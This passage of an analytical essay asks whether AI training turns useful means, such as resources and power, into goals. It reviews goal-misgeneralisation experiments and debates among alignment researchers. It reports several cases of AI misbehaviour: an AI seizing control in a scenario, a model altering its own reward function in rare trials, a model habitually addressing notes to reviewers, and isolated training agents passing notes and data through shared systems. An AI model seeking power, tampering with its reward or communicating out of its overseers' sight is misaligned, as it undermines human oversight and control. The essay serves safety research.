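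Cotra's account supports the claim that training turns useful tendencies into goals, but the power-seeking in it comes from reasoning. None of the early drives she lists is a drive for power. Alex, the AI in her scenario, seizes control because control would serve whatever it wants, including a high reward if that is what it wants. So she isn't quite predicting that training will instil a desire for power, though people sometimes cite her for that.

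Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's 2025 behavioural selection model also concerns motives that training selects through the behaviour they produce. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post by one of its authors, explains that motives matter because systems that act almost identically in training can act very differently in use if their motives differ. The post also acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them. We can't tell from the reward history alone whether a system would notice that it keeps collecting resources for no purpose and decide to stop, or decide that it values resources and start planning for them more carefully.

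### Would a trained system simply want reward?

Turner argues that a system trained with reward won't necessarily want reward. If it did, it would treat everything else as a means to reward, and there would be no separate drive for power to explain. In his account, reward changes what a system tends to do, whether or not the system thinks about reward. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot is attending to the trash at those moments, so the updates strengthen its tendency to notice trash, pick it up and put it away. If it later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training never rewarded it for wanting the button pressed.

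Turner supports this by pointing out that humans don't try to maximise their genetic fitness, even though evolution selected for it, so we can't infer that a system wants something merely because training selected for it. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as reaching the goal.

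This gives the training reading some support, because the score itself need not become the system's goal and other goals can form, as they did in people. It also counts against the evolution-only reading, because a developer can't choose the system's goals just by choosing a harmless score.

But in Turner's examples, training is more likely to make the task a goal than the means. His robot comes to value putting trash away, which is what its developers wanted. Whether it also comes to value having more bins depends on how regularly extra bins accompanied reward. In the resources example, collecting resources is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, so training selects for it less strongly than for success itself. The essay also weakens one familiar argument for expecting AI to seek power, that a system that wants reward has reason to take control of whatever supplies it. Turner quotes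 another researcher, Quintin Pope, who thinks the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. That would be reasoned power-seeking, and it could arise from the goal of putting trash away.

In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm has no built-in model of the world to plan with. A network trained this way could still learn to plan internally, so the claim also covers some systems that plan. It therefore remains open to the objection that such a network could learn to plan for reward.

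The distinction also applies to people and animals. De Font Reaulx describes a similar puzzle about using reinforcement learning to model them. Whatever plays the role of reward in us must be simple enough to match our inborn signals, but apparently it must also be what we are trying to achieve. Sweetness, for example, meets the first requirement, but few people would say it is their aim in life.

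Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later reviewed the essay and withdrew one of its arguments. He had reasoned that a system early in reinforcement learning hasn't yet learned about reward, so training can't strengthen thoughts about it. That doesn't hold for language models, which learn about reward during pretraining. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will pursue reward for its own sake, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such a system spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead their model, Claude, step by step towards altering its own reward function. It did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

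The correction matters for power too, because a language model starts reinforcement learning with some idea of what money, access and influence are good for. Training could strengthen a general attraction to them without first having to teach the model what they are good for. It could just as well strengthen the model's existing ability to judge when they help, which prevents a drive from forming in the two-number example.

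### Amodei's objection

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, restates the training argument and then criticises it. As he presents it, developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many different environments, and gaining power helps with all of them. The argument concludes that the model will "generalize the lesson" in one of two ways. Either it acquires a built-in inclination towards power, or it gets used to thinking through each task in a way that predictably ends with it seeking power. The first is what we have been calling a drive, and the second is reasoned power-seeking. On this argument, either one carries over to the real world, which the model treats as another task.

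Amodei thinks the argument is a vague story about incentives that people have mistaken for a proof. One hidden assumption, he says, is that a model single-mindedly pursues one coherent, narrow goal and chooses its actions purely by their consequences. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. Models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", from pretraining, and later training is thought to select among these more than it creates a new goal. Later training can also teach a model *how* to do a task, so it doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

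This is a good objection to the second half of the argument. If a model has learned acceptable ways of writing an app, it may never evaluate whether more power would help. The objection is much weaker against the first half, because a drive for power doesn't require a single coherent goal. People have such drives alongside affection, laziness and a sense of fairness, and in the resources example g can grow in a system with any number of other motives. Amodei himself allows that power-seeking could emerge as a persona. His comparison clearly describes a drive for power: people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to accomplish.

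Amodei also objects that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding theories about them turn out to be wrong, especially theories about how a model will generalise from millions of environments. This objection applies to both halves. He rejects the claim that power-seeking is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he accepts that training produces many strange behaviours, that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and that some fraction will be destructive.

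His point about generalisation also applies to the resources example, where a single parameter controls collecting in every task by assumption. A real network might learn a general tendency to acquire things, or many unrelated habits, such as saving files before editing them and checking the fuel before a race. Only the general tendency would lead a system to gather resources in a kind of task it had never seen, and the policy-gradient formula doesn't determine which a network will learn.

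## Have trained agents kept pursuing the means after it stopped being useful?

Agents have done this in at least one simple game, which Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The player needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to test agents on it, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents in mazes where keys were scarce, then moved them to mazes where keys were plentiful. The agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

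### Keys and chests

The agent picks up any key it touches and keeps it in an inventory. When it touches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so at least half the keys in the test mazes were useless.

The agent's network chose each move from the pixels on the current screen, with no memory of earlier screens. Langosco and colleagues trained it with a common policy-gradient method for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. With so many levels, it couldn't do well by memorising a few layouts.

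In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This earned it nothing and delayed the reward. Occasionally it was distracted by its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys pictured there instead of opening chests.

Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour and show that average reward was much lower in the test mazes, but they don't count the surplus keys, so it is hard to judge from their experiment how strong the tendency was.

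This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal in new conditions that coincided with the intended one only during training. Keys play much the same role here as calories do in the history of the human taste for sugar.

### Why couldn't training separate the two goals?

The agent might have learned to collect every key, or to collect a key only when it holds fewer keys than there are closed chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication with exact numbers for comparing these rules. Most of the training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests.

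| Maze | Keys the agent can use | Keys taken under "collect every key" | Keys taken under "collect the keys you need" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 10 | 3 |

In the first kind of maze, the agent can never hold more than three keys, and at least seven chests are always closed. The agent therefore takes every key it finds and earns the same reward under either rule. An agent that valued keys for their own sake might collect them slightly too early, but it would still open the chests.

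*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point as a lemma: if the training environment doesn't distinguish between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments. The lemma doesn't specify which goal the agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn goals that are simpler, or that they achieve more often, than the intended one. Collecting every key is simpler than collecting the right number because it requires no counting.

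The policy-gradient account predicts this result when training includes no mazes with spare keys. Each successful run strengthens key-collecting, and nothing weakens it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues are better known for their experiment with CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

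CoinRun is weaker evidence than the keys and chests experiment about how training turns a means into a goal. The end of the level was just where the coin happened to be, and reaching it without the coin would have earned nothing. Running right is arguably a means of reaching the coin, but a key is a means in a stronger sense because no chest opens without one. A drive for power would be more like a drive for keys, since power helps an agent get other things.

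The agents may also get the coin by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, but some of those coins were probably on its path anyway. Langosco and colleagues checked for this by working out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it somewhat less often, so they weren't completely indifferent to it.

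The CoinRun experiment also showed that an agent's value estimates can be a misleading guide to its goals. The estimates, which the agent learned alongside its policy, were highest when it stood at the wall where the coin used to be. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. So if an agent's value estimates rise when it gets a key, that alone doesn't show that its actions aim at having keys.

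### What reduced the effect?

The most effective remedy was to include training levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to get coins anywhere in the level.

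Agents needed more varied training in the keys-and-chests mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for 400 million steps, varying the share of mazes with plentiful keys from zero to 10%, and included a version where all the mazes had plentiful keys for comparison. Under ordinary training, agents collected too many keys unless the share was about 10%. Carrying more than three keys in the test mazes suggests needless collecting, and agents that earned less reward tended to carry more keys, so the low reward didn't come from a general inability to cope with the new mazes.

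The habit may be hard to remove partly because needless collecting reduces the reward so little. The replication discounted rewards by 0.1% per step, so a 20-step detour made the next chest worth only about 2% less. The agent lost much more if it reached the 128-step time limit. But the small penalty can't be the full explanation. In another of the games, the agents learned to go to the corner where the cheese had usually been. This mistake could lose them the entire reward, yet it also took about 10% of changed levels to correct.

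Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the training mazes by regret, the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's score. An agent that wastes time on spare keys has high regret in mazes with many keys, so the program gives it more of those mazes. The most advanced version calculated the best possible score exactly and was robust even when only one maze in 100,000 had many keys to begin with.

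But developers rarely know the best possible score for a realistic task. When the same program estimated that score from the agent's own best past result, it did worse than ordinary training at keys and chests. An agent rarely opens all the chests by luck when there are only three, so the estimate was too low to show how much time the agent was wasting.

All but one of these remedies required the developers, or their software, to produce levels where the means was no longer useful and to reward the right behaviour there. The exception was a method that continued learning in the changed levels without any reward information. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* reports that an agent trained this way generalised correctly, though to coins and not to keys.

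### Do goals survive further training?

None of the experiments described so far changed what earned a reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to an old goal when a second stage of training rewards something else. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained copies of them to reach a different object. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first.

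After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second object had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A goal that forms early can therefore persist and interfere with later ones.

The agents' preferences were also surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. For about 90% of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, even though the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training.

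This supports the claim that acquired goals can persist, but it doesn't show a means becoming a goal, because the agents were rewarded for reaching the object itself. The old preference could also survive fairly easily, because the second stage for these 108 agents used mazes containing only the new object, so they never lost reward by going to the old one.

### Habit or desire?

An agent can persist with a useless action without wanting anything. Psychologists test for this in animals using outcome devaluation. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a typical experiment, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds the rat until it is full and observes whether it still presses the lever when no food comes out. The rat should stop if it was pressing to get food and continue if it was pressing out of habit.

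Extensively trained animals often keep pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), they do this even when experimenters have made the food unpleasant by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride. The key-collecting agents also had a lot of practice, so their behaviour could be a similar habit.

But an agent with a drive for keys would also continue. A habit produces a familiar response to a familiar cue, whereas a drive, such as hunger, can lead an agent to use whatever method works. There is some evidence for both. The agents found their way to keys through mazes they had never seen, so they had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves. However, an agent that wanted to *have* keys would gain nothing by chasing pictures of keys it already had, so that behaviour seems more like a simple rule to head for anything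 that looks like a key.

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the same action can come from habit, a goal, or both, so its cause is hard to infer from behaviour alone. Researchers can also examine a neural network's internals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels in a maze-solving network that tracked the cheese's location. They could redirect the agent by changing a single internal value. They concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context.

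A similar study of a key-collecting network could check whether its response to a nearby key weakens once the agent has enough keys. If the response doesn't weaken, the agent probably isn't taking into account what the keys are for. That would count against reasoning as the cause of the collecting, but it wouldn't show whether the cause is a drive or a habit.

### Could a better planner have worked it out?

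The result is harder to apply to more capable systems because the agents had limited abilities. An agent that can plan might see that it already has enough keys and go straight to the chests. As in the evolutionary models, such an agent would also gain less from a liking for keys.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used much the same kind of network as the original experiment, again without memory, so their replication doesn't show whether larger agents or better planners would behave differently. It should be possible to find out. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, learned to search ahead for a sequence of moves, even though it wasn't given a model of the game to plan with. Researchers could train a similar agent on keys and chests.

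Better planning wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If the agent had already developed a drive for keys, planning would also help it find more of them.

### What would a better experiment measure?

A better experiment would first devalue the chests. The agent could learn, in tasks without keys, that a red light means chests are empty. Researchers would then turn on the red light in a maze full of keys. To separate a habit from a drive, they could also put some keys behind a block that the agent has learned to push in a different task, but has never pushed to get a key. These are the results we should expect with the red light on:

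| Why the agent collects keys | Keys in the open | Keys behind a block |
|---|---|---|
| To open chests | leaves them | leaves them |
| Habit | takes them | mostly leaves them |
| Drive for keys | takes them | takes them |

The level should also continue after the agent opens the last chest. The 2025 version ended once the agent had opened as many chests as possible, so nobody could see whether it would have kept collecting keys when there was nothing left to open.

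*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points out that researchers can copy a trained machine exactly and use a copy without the relevant history as the control. Here, researchers could train one copy with scarce keys and another with plentiful keys, then compare how many surplus keys each collects. Repeating this at several points in training would show whether needless collecting appears early and then fades, as we would expect from the policy-gradient example. These agents are also better suited to this test than language models because they have never read about people who hoard, so they can't be imitating them.

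The experiment should also include a means that doesn't run out. An agent that likes keys too much may still open the chests once it has collected all the keys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight liking for a means can be disastrous if the agent can enjoy the means continuously but reach the end only occasionally.

For example, suppose an agent waits about 100 steps for an opportunity, spends one step on a means that costs 1 point, and then reaches an end worth 20 points. Repeating this cycle earns about 0.19 points per step. But suppose the agent mistakenly values each step at the means at 1 point, a twentieth of the value of the end. Under that valuation, staying at the means earns 1 point per step, while repeating the cycle earns about 0.21. The agent therefore stays at the means forever and actually loses 1 point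 per step.

Marklund and colleagues show that this mistake can arise when developers use a common method to learn a reward from people's choices, because people often choose things for what they lead to. They don't show that an agent trained on the correct reward would come to pursue the means for its own sake. But an agent can keep accumulating money and computing power, which makes them more like the example in their paper than like a maze with ten keys.

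Finally, researchers could add a resource the agent has never seen, such as fuel or tools, and let it learn what the resource does without rewarding it for collecting any. If the agent collects only keys, it has at most a drive for keys. If it also gathers spare fuel after learning that the surplus is useless, that would be evidence of a more general drive for resources.

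## Is gradient training enough like natural selection for the parallel to hold?

The agents that hoarded keys did not evolve, so natural selection can't be the only process that leaves a system pursuing a means it no longer needs. But a possible habit in a small maze is very different from human ambition, and people who expect training to produce a drive for power usually rely on the human case as well. How far they can rely on it depends on how closely gradient training resembles natural selection. Critics are right that the two processes change different things, but some of their points make the human case more relevant to AI.

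### What each process changes

Natural selection shapes a person's opinions and plans only indirectly. It changes genes, which guide the growth of a brain with certain learning rules and with reward circuits that respond to events such as tasting sugar or getting hurt. Most of what a person wants then takes shape over decades of learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes evolution as having built both a learner and its teacher inside the same brain.

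A genome also has little room for information. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing our inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. People have about 25,000 genes but about 100 trillion connections between brain cells.

Developers choose the learning rule and the score, and every step of gradient training then changes the connections in the network, which directly changes its policy.

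| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | genes | connections in a brain | parameters of a network |
| What it responds to | surviving descendants | signals from inborn reward circuits | a score that developers choose |
| What happens to the lessons | they pass to offspring | most die with the individual | they stay in the parameters |

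On the first two rows, training looks more like a lifetime of learning than like evolution. Learning also makes updates far more often than evolution does. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which selection makes one.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes drew a similar distinction in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He expects people to create human-level AI by writing a brain-like learning algorithm themselves. The programmers would then take evolution's place, and training would correspond to learning within a lifetime. In the analogy he rejects, people write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, and its automated search finds an inner algorithm, as evolution found the one in the human brain. Byrnes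 thinks human-level AI is unlikely to be created that way.

Byrnes doesn't think today's language models fit that picture, however. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he points out that a model fresh from pretraining outputs the text it predicts will come next. A person watching someone else act also predicts what she will see and hear, but those predictions don't command her muscles, and she copies the action only if she wants to. So pretraining has no close biological equivalent, and the comparison between training and learning within a lifetime applies best to reinforcement learning.

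### Can genes specify a desire for power?

Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome can't directly specify human values and biases. He compares it to a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will form some concept of a tree as it learns, but nobody can say before training which parts of the network will hold it. The genome likewise can't specify where a brain will store the concepts it learns. Turner infers that it can't encode a circuit that detects when you are thinking about seeking power, or when you believe that someone outranks you. It can connect a reward to the senses, because the nerves from the eye arrive at a predictable place, so it might specify a detector for cute faces.

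Turner argues that the brains of people born blind develop very differently, so a circuit that looked for the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it. Such a circuit therefore can't be what makes blind people care about others. This is Turner's answer to the objection that learned concepts tend to end up in roughly the same place in everyone.

If Turner is right, natural selection didn't build in a drive for rank directly. It could have built in rewards for simpler things that usually came with rank, perhaps other people's smiles or a feeling of safety, and each brain then learned what brought them. An adult would then want power partly because they had learned to like it.

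Turner first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found a way around the problem, raised it to 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%. These estimates seem too low to me, given the routes that commenters suggested. One suggested imprinting, in which a young animal becomes attached to whatever meets a crude inborn description at the right age. The inborn circuit only has to pick out the right target early on, and learning supplies the detail. Another suggested that genes can rely on the body's older control systems, which steered animals towards food and away from danger before complex brains existed.

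A third commenter reported that researchers have moved away from the idea that fear of snakes is inborn. People may instead inherit a tendency to notice snake-like shapes, which makes them more likely to learn the fear. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument about snakes and mushrooms is unaffected, because it concerns which fears selection would favour, not how the brain produces them. Likewise, someone who enjoys having control needs no further reason to want it, however they came to enjoy it.

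Gradient training avoids Turner's obstacle because it adjusts the parameters that hold a network's concepts without anyone having to find them first. If a language model already has a concept of control over other systems, and acting on it earns reward, training can attach a tendency to that concept directly, whereas evolution would have had to work through cues such as smiles. In this respect, a drive for power could form more easily in a network than in an animal.

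The same ability helps developers who want to instil something good. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that no dog's genome encodes the concept of an ideal companion, and that gradient descent is vastly better than breeding at putting such complex concepts into a network. Training can therefore target both the intended goal and a means more precisely than selection could.

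### Is the human case evidence at all?

Pope says gradient training is not enough like natural selection for the parallel to hold. He mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", a prediction that AI systems' abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods that kept them safe stop working. People who make this prediction often point out that human technology took off far faster than evolution had ever changed us. Pope explains the takeoff by the two-level process. Each animal learned an enormous amount, but nearly all of it was lost when the animal died, until human culture allowed learning to accumulate.

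He says an AI developer could repeat this only by building an inner learner whose objective doesn't include human values, giving it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and letting it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing about fuel tanks from that.

Pope's second objection bears directly on drives. Pope argues that ancestral and modern people are more like two training runs of the same system on different data than one system moved to a new environment, because a modern person's brain has learned since birth from the food around her. Our taste for ice cream, which people often describe as the result of training in one environment and operating in another, therefore reveals little about how a trained system behaves when conditions change.

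This makes sugar weaker evidence that drives persist. The liking for sugar did outlast the conditions that produced it, but every child still learns it through circuits that reward sweetness. A deployed language model normally has no such reward circuits operating, so evidence that drives persist in AI has to come from AI. The keys-and-chests experiment provides the kind of evidence that Pope finds missing in human evolution, because the same agents faced both kinds of maze.

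Pope concludes that if we understand why something happened in evolution, and the cause doesn't apply to AI, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases. Pope replied that the causes of evolutionary outcomes differ too much from the causes of AI outcomes. He added that comparing evolution to the programmers rather than to the training algorithm doesn't help, because programmers choose an algorithm for reasons unrelated to how evolution arrived at one.

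I think Pope's rule is sound but doesn't exclude the argument about drives. He argues that the takeoff happened because what each person learned had kept being lost at death. Rayo and Robson argue instead that drives arise because a person lacks information that selection has accumulated. We still have to ask whether this second cause operates in training.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* raises a different objection, that evolution didn't fail with humans, since human intelligence has been a huge success when judged by the number of descendants. That may be so, but a drive doesn't have to defeat its original purpose to count as one. Our ancestors' liking for sugar was already a drive when it still served them well.

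### Yudkowsky and Soares on trained goals

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to argue that developers won't get the goals they train for. Natural selection favoured finding calories, which led people to like sweetness, and they later invented sweeteners with almost no calories. Someone who knew only what selection favoured could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals of trained AI systems to differ from the training target in similarly unpredictable ways.

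Pope could answer that people learn to enjoy diet drinks from their own reward circuits. They do, but selection for calories built those circuits, and they respond to things that contain no calories. There is still a gap between what evolution selected for, which is genes' effect on reproduction, and the reward circuits it produced. With AI, a similar gap could arise between what developers want and what they score, or between the score and what the policy pursues.

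A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* replies that people train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time, which flatly contradicts the idea that outer training can't shape inner goals. This is good evidence about how systems behave on tasks like those in training. But the key-collecting agents also succeeded in their training mazes, and they collected, and perhaps wanted, the wrong thing in other mazes.

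Unpredictable goals would be a problem for the view that training creates a drive for power, because if nobody can foresee what a trained system will want, nobody can foresee that it will want power. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to predict such a drive, because they expect an AI to seek power as a means to whatever it ends up wanting. Soares made a related argument two years earlier in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He expects powerful AI systems to steer towards outcomes because people are trying to build systems that can, and he expects those outcomes to contain nothing good by default. His argument is a reason to expect reasoned power-seeking, and one could accept all of it while doubting that training creates a drive for power.

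### What developers control

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose and Pope argue that developers have far better tools for shaping behaviour than evolution had or parents have. Parents can offer only role models, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes rebel by doing the opposite. Belrose and Pope write that "when it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system". Developers can control everything a network observes, reset its memory, repeat an experiment exactly, and calculate which change to its parameters would produce the behaviour they want.

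This view is right that nothing resembling the human reward for status gets into an AI unless developers put it there. But as the policy-gradient example showed, a general tendency to collect resources can develop even when training rewards only success at the task.

Belrose and Pope reply that if an AI secretly planned to kill you, gradient descent would weaken the plan, because the circuitry behind it could be doing more to improve the AI's training score. Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't overwrite it. He guesses that brains edit desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which passes value back from later steps to earlier ones and is much cruder than gradient descent.

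If Byrnes's guess is right, today's networks should have fewer useless desires than people do. But the argument applies only to desires that are useless in training. If a liking for resources raises the training score, gradient descent would not tend to remove it.

Developers can still look for such tendencies and train them away, which selection never could. Belrose bases her optimism on this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), where she argues that safety depends on tight feedback loops because nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to the later essay of that name, Soares agrees that access to a network's parameters is a reason for hope, but says that access is very different from understanding and that research into what goes on inside networks is slow. Until that research advances, developers can correct only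 the tendencies that show in a system's behavior.

### If training resembles a lifetime

If Pope and Byrnes are right that reinforcement learning has more in common with one person's learning than with evolution, that removes one way an AI could get a drive for power. But brains also turn means into ends as they learn. A dog that goes for a walk whenever its owner picks up the lead soon gets excited about the lead, though nothing in its ancestry prepared it to care about leads. Pope says that human learning within a lifetime is a much more informative comparison for AI than evolution, so he can't dismiss such cases as peculiar to evolution.

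If Turner is right about the genome, the human desire for power comes largely from learning within a lifetime, which makes the comparison with AI closer than it first seemed. On this view, evolution gave people rewards for simple things, and years of learning what leads to those things make some adults want power for its own sake. Developers also reward AI for simple things, such as passing tests, and a great deal of training might have a similar effect.

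Learned likings fade only while learning continues, and a deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed. The model can still learn from the text in front of it, so it may learn that extra access is now useless while any liking for access that training left in its parameters stays unchanged. A comment thread on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* also distinguishes these two kinds of learning, and one participant argues that only learning in the parameters can keep improving a system without limit.

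Human learning also includes restraints that training might lack. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes much of human morality and self-image to what he calls Approval Reward, an inborn part of the brain's reward system. He thinks optimists expect future AI systems to have something like it, as people and today's language models do, and pessimists expect them not to. People who acquire a taste for power usually also acquire a wish for others to think well of them. A system trained only on whether it finished the job might acquire the taste for power without the wish for approval.

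### The three conditions in AI training

In the evolutionary models, compiling a drive, or building it in, is worthwhile if the selecting process has information that the agent lacks, or if the agent can't work out what its own information implies. The link between the means and the end must also be stable during selection.

If a coding model's prompt states the objective, lists the available tools and explains what each is for, the model resembles the woman in the root-digging example who knows the stable benefit of the roots. She does best with no liking for digging. Stating the objective alone isn't enough, because the woman who needed the liking also knew that she wanted offspring but didn't know how much the roots helped.

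Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking for wider file permissions at the start raises a model's chance of success from 60% to 63%, because a few tasks turn out to need a file that nobody mentioned. No single task would show the benefit, and seeing it clearly would take a comparison of roughly 2,000 tasks done each way. Training can cover millions of tasks, so it can store the lesson in the model's parameters. The model is in the same position as the parents Robson and Robalino describe, who have too few children to learn from experience which option is better.

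A model loses anything it works out during a task when the task ends, unless training writes it into the parameters. This makes gradient training more like natural selection because, in Pope's account, what an animal learns is also lost when the animal dies. One difference is that training can reward particular steps within a task, while selection depends only on how many descendants an animal leaves.

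But training can store the lesson as knowledge rather than as a liking. Samuelson and Swinkels thought selection couldn't build nutritional facts into us, whereas pretraining puts far more than that into a language model. A model with the knowledge that wider permissions help in about 3% of tasks can request them by default and stop when it has information that the current task doesn't need them. I think this is the most important difference between training and selection, and it counts against the training reading. It isn't decisive, because an update that makes requests more likely can strengthen the knowledge, the liking or both.

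The second condition depends on how much a system can reason before it acts. A ready-made preference is more useful to a model that answers at once, or that loses points for long answers, than to one that can reason for an hour. As developers allow longer reasoning, the advantage of new drives should shrink.

| How gradient training differs from natural selection | Effect on drives for useful means |
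|---|---|
| It can store detailed knowledge of what a means is worth | makes them less likely |
| A prompt can state the objective and the relevant facts | makes them less likely |
| Developers can observe the result and retrain | makes them less likely, if developers notice them |
| It can attach value directly to a learned concept, such as control | makes them more likely |
| Changes to the parameters usually stop before use | makes existing ones last longer |

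The third condition is easier for training to meet than it was for selection. The link between means and end had to hold over many generations for a drive to evolve in humans, but it only has to hold for a single training run, which may last just weeks or months, for one to form in a network. Developers can also break the link at any time by changing the tasks, but this will affect the drive only if they keep training the model.

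## Does AI training reward gaining power, as ancestral life did?

Gradient training could turn useful strategies into drives and still produce only odd but harmless habits. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model it was training, Claude Mythos Preview, kept writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had learned this from other tasks, whose prompts did mention one. The notes had presumably helped it score well there, and the habit spread to tasks where they were useless. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the tasks.

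Writing to a reviewer gives a model no power over anyone. Reward can produce a drive for power only if gaining power raises the score, which is the third line of the training reading.

### What made power worth having

Our ancestors competed for limited mates and food, so a man who could push others aside, or whom others chose to follow, got more of both. He could also keep much of what he gained. Land, stored food and allies were still useful the following year, and some of them passed to his children. Nobody outside the contest judged how he had got them. Rivals might take revenge, but a bully's surviving children counted as much towards his fitness as anyone else's.

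AI training can be very different from ancestral life. *Marathoner* (2026) describes a system for training an agent on extremely long tasks. The software creates a sandbox for each attempt. The agent earns 1 point if its work passes every automatic test, and 0.5 more if a language model judges that it did something highly valuable late in the attempt. This scoring doesn't set the agent against a rival or reward it for the resources it holds at the end.

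| What made power pay | Ancestral life | A typical training task | Where training comes closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | others wanted the same mates and food | one agent works alone | games between agents |
| Gains that last | land and allies stayed useful for years | each attempt starts afresh | very long tasks, or storage that several attempts share |
| No outside judge | only surviving descendants counted | developers choose the score | actions that the grader doesn't notice |

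Starting each task afresh makes a large difference. In the earlier example, an agent that spent ten steps of a fifteen-step task doubling its speed produced 10 units instead of 15. If it could keep the extra speed for a second task of the same length, it would produce 40 units over the two tasks, compared with 30 if it never increased its speed.

Even then, training might not favour gathering resources. Each attempt usually gets its own reward, so the attempt that gathered the resources would look like a failure, and the later attempt that used them would get the credit. Training would therefore reinforce looking for resources left by other attempts more than leaving resources behind.

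Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company reports that some agents that were supposed to train in isolation left notes in shared systems, often just as a memory aid. Other agents found the notes and realised they could communicate there. Serious cases, such as sharing data, became more common over one training run. OpenAI believes the behaviour started when agents carried over habits from training in which they were allowed to work together. An agent that finds another's answer can earn more reward, whatever the other agent intended.

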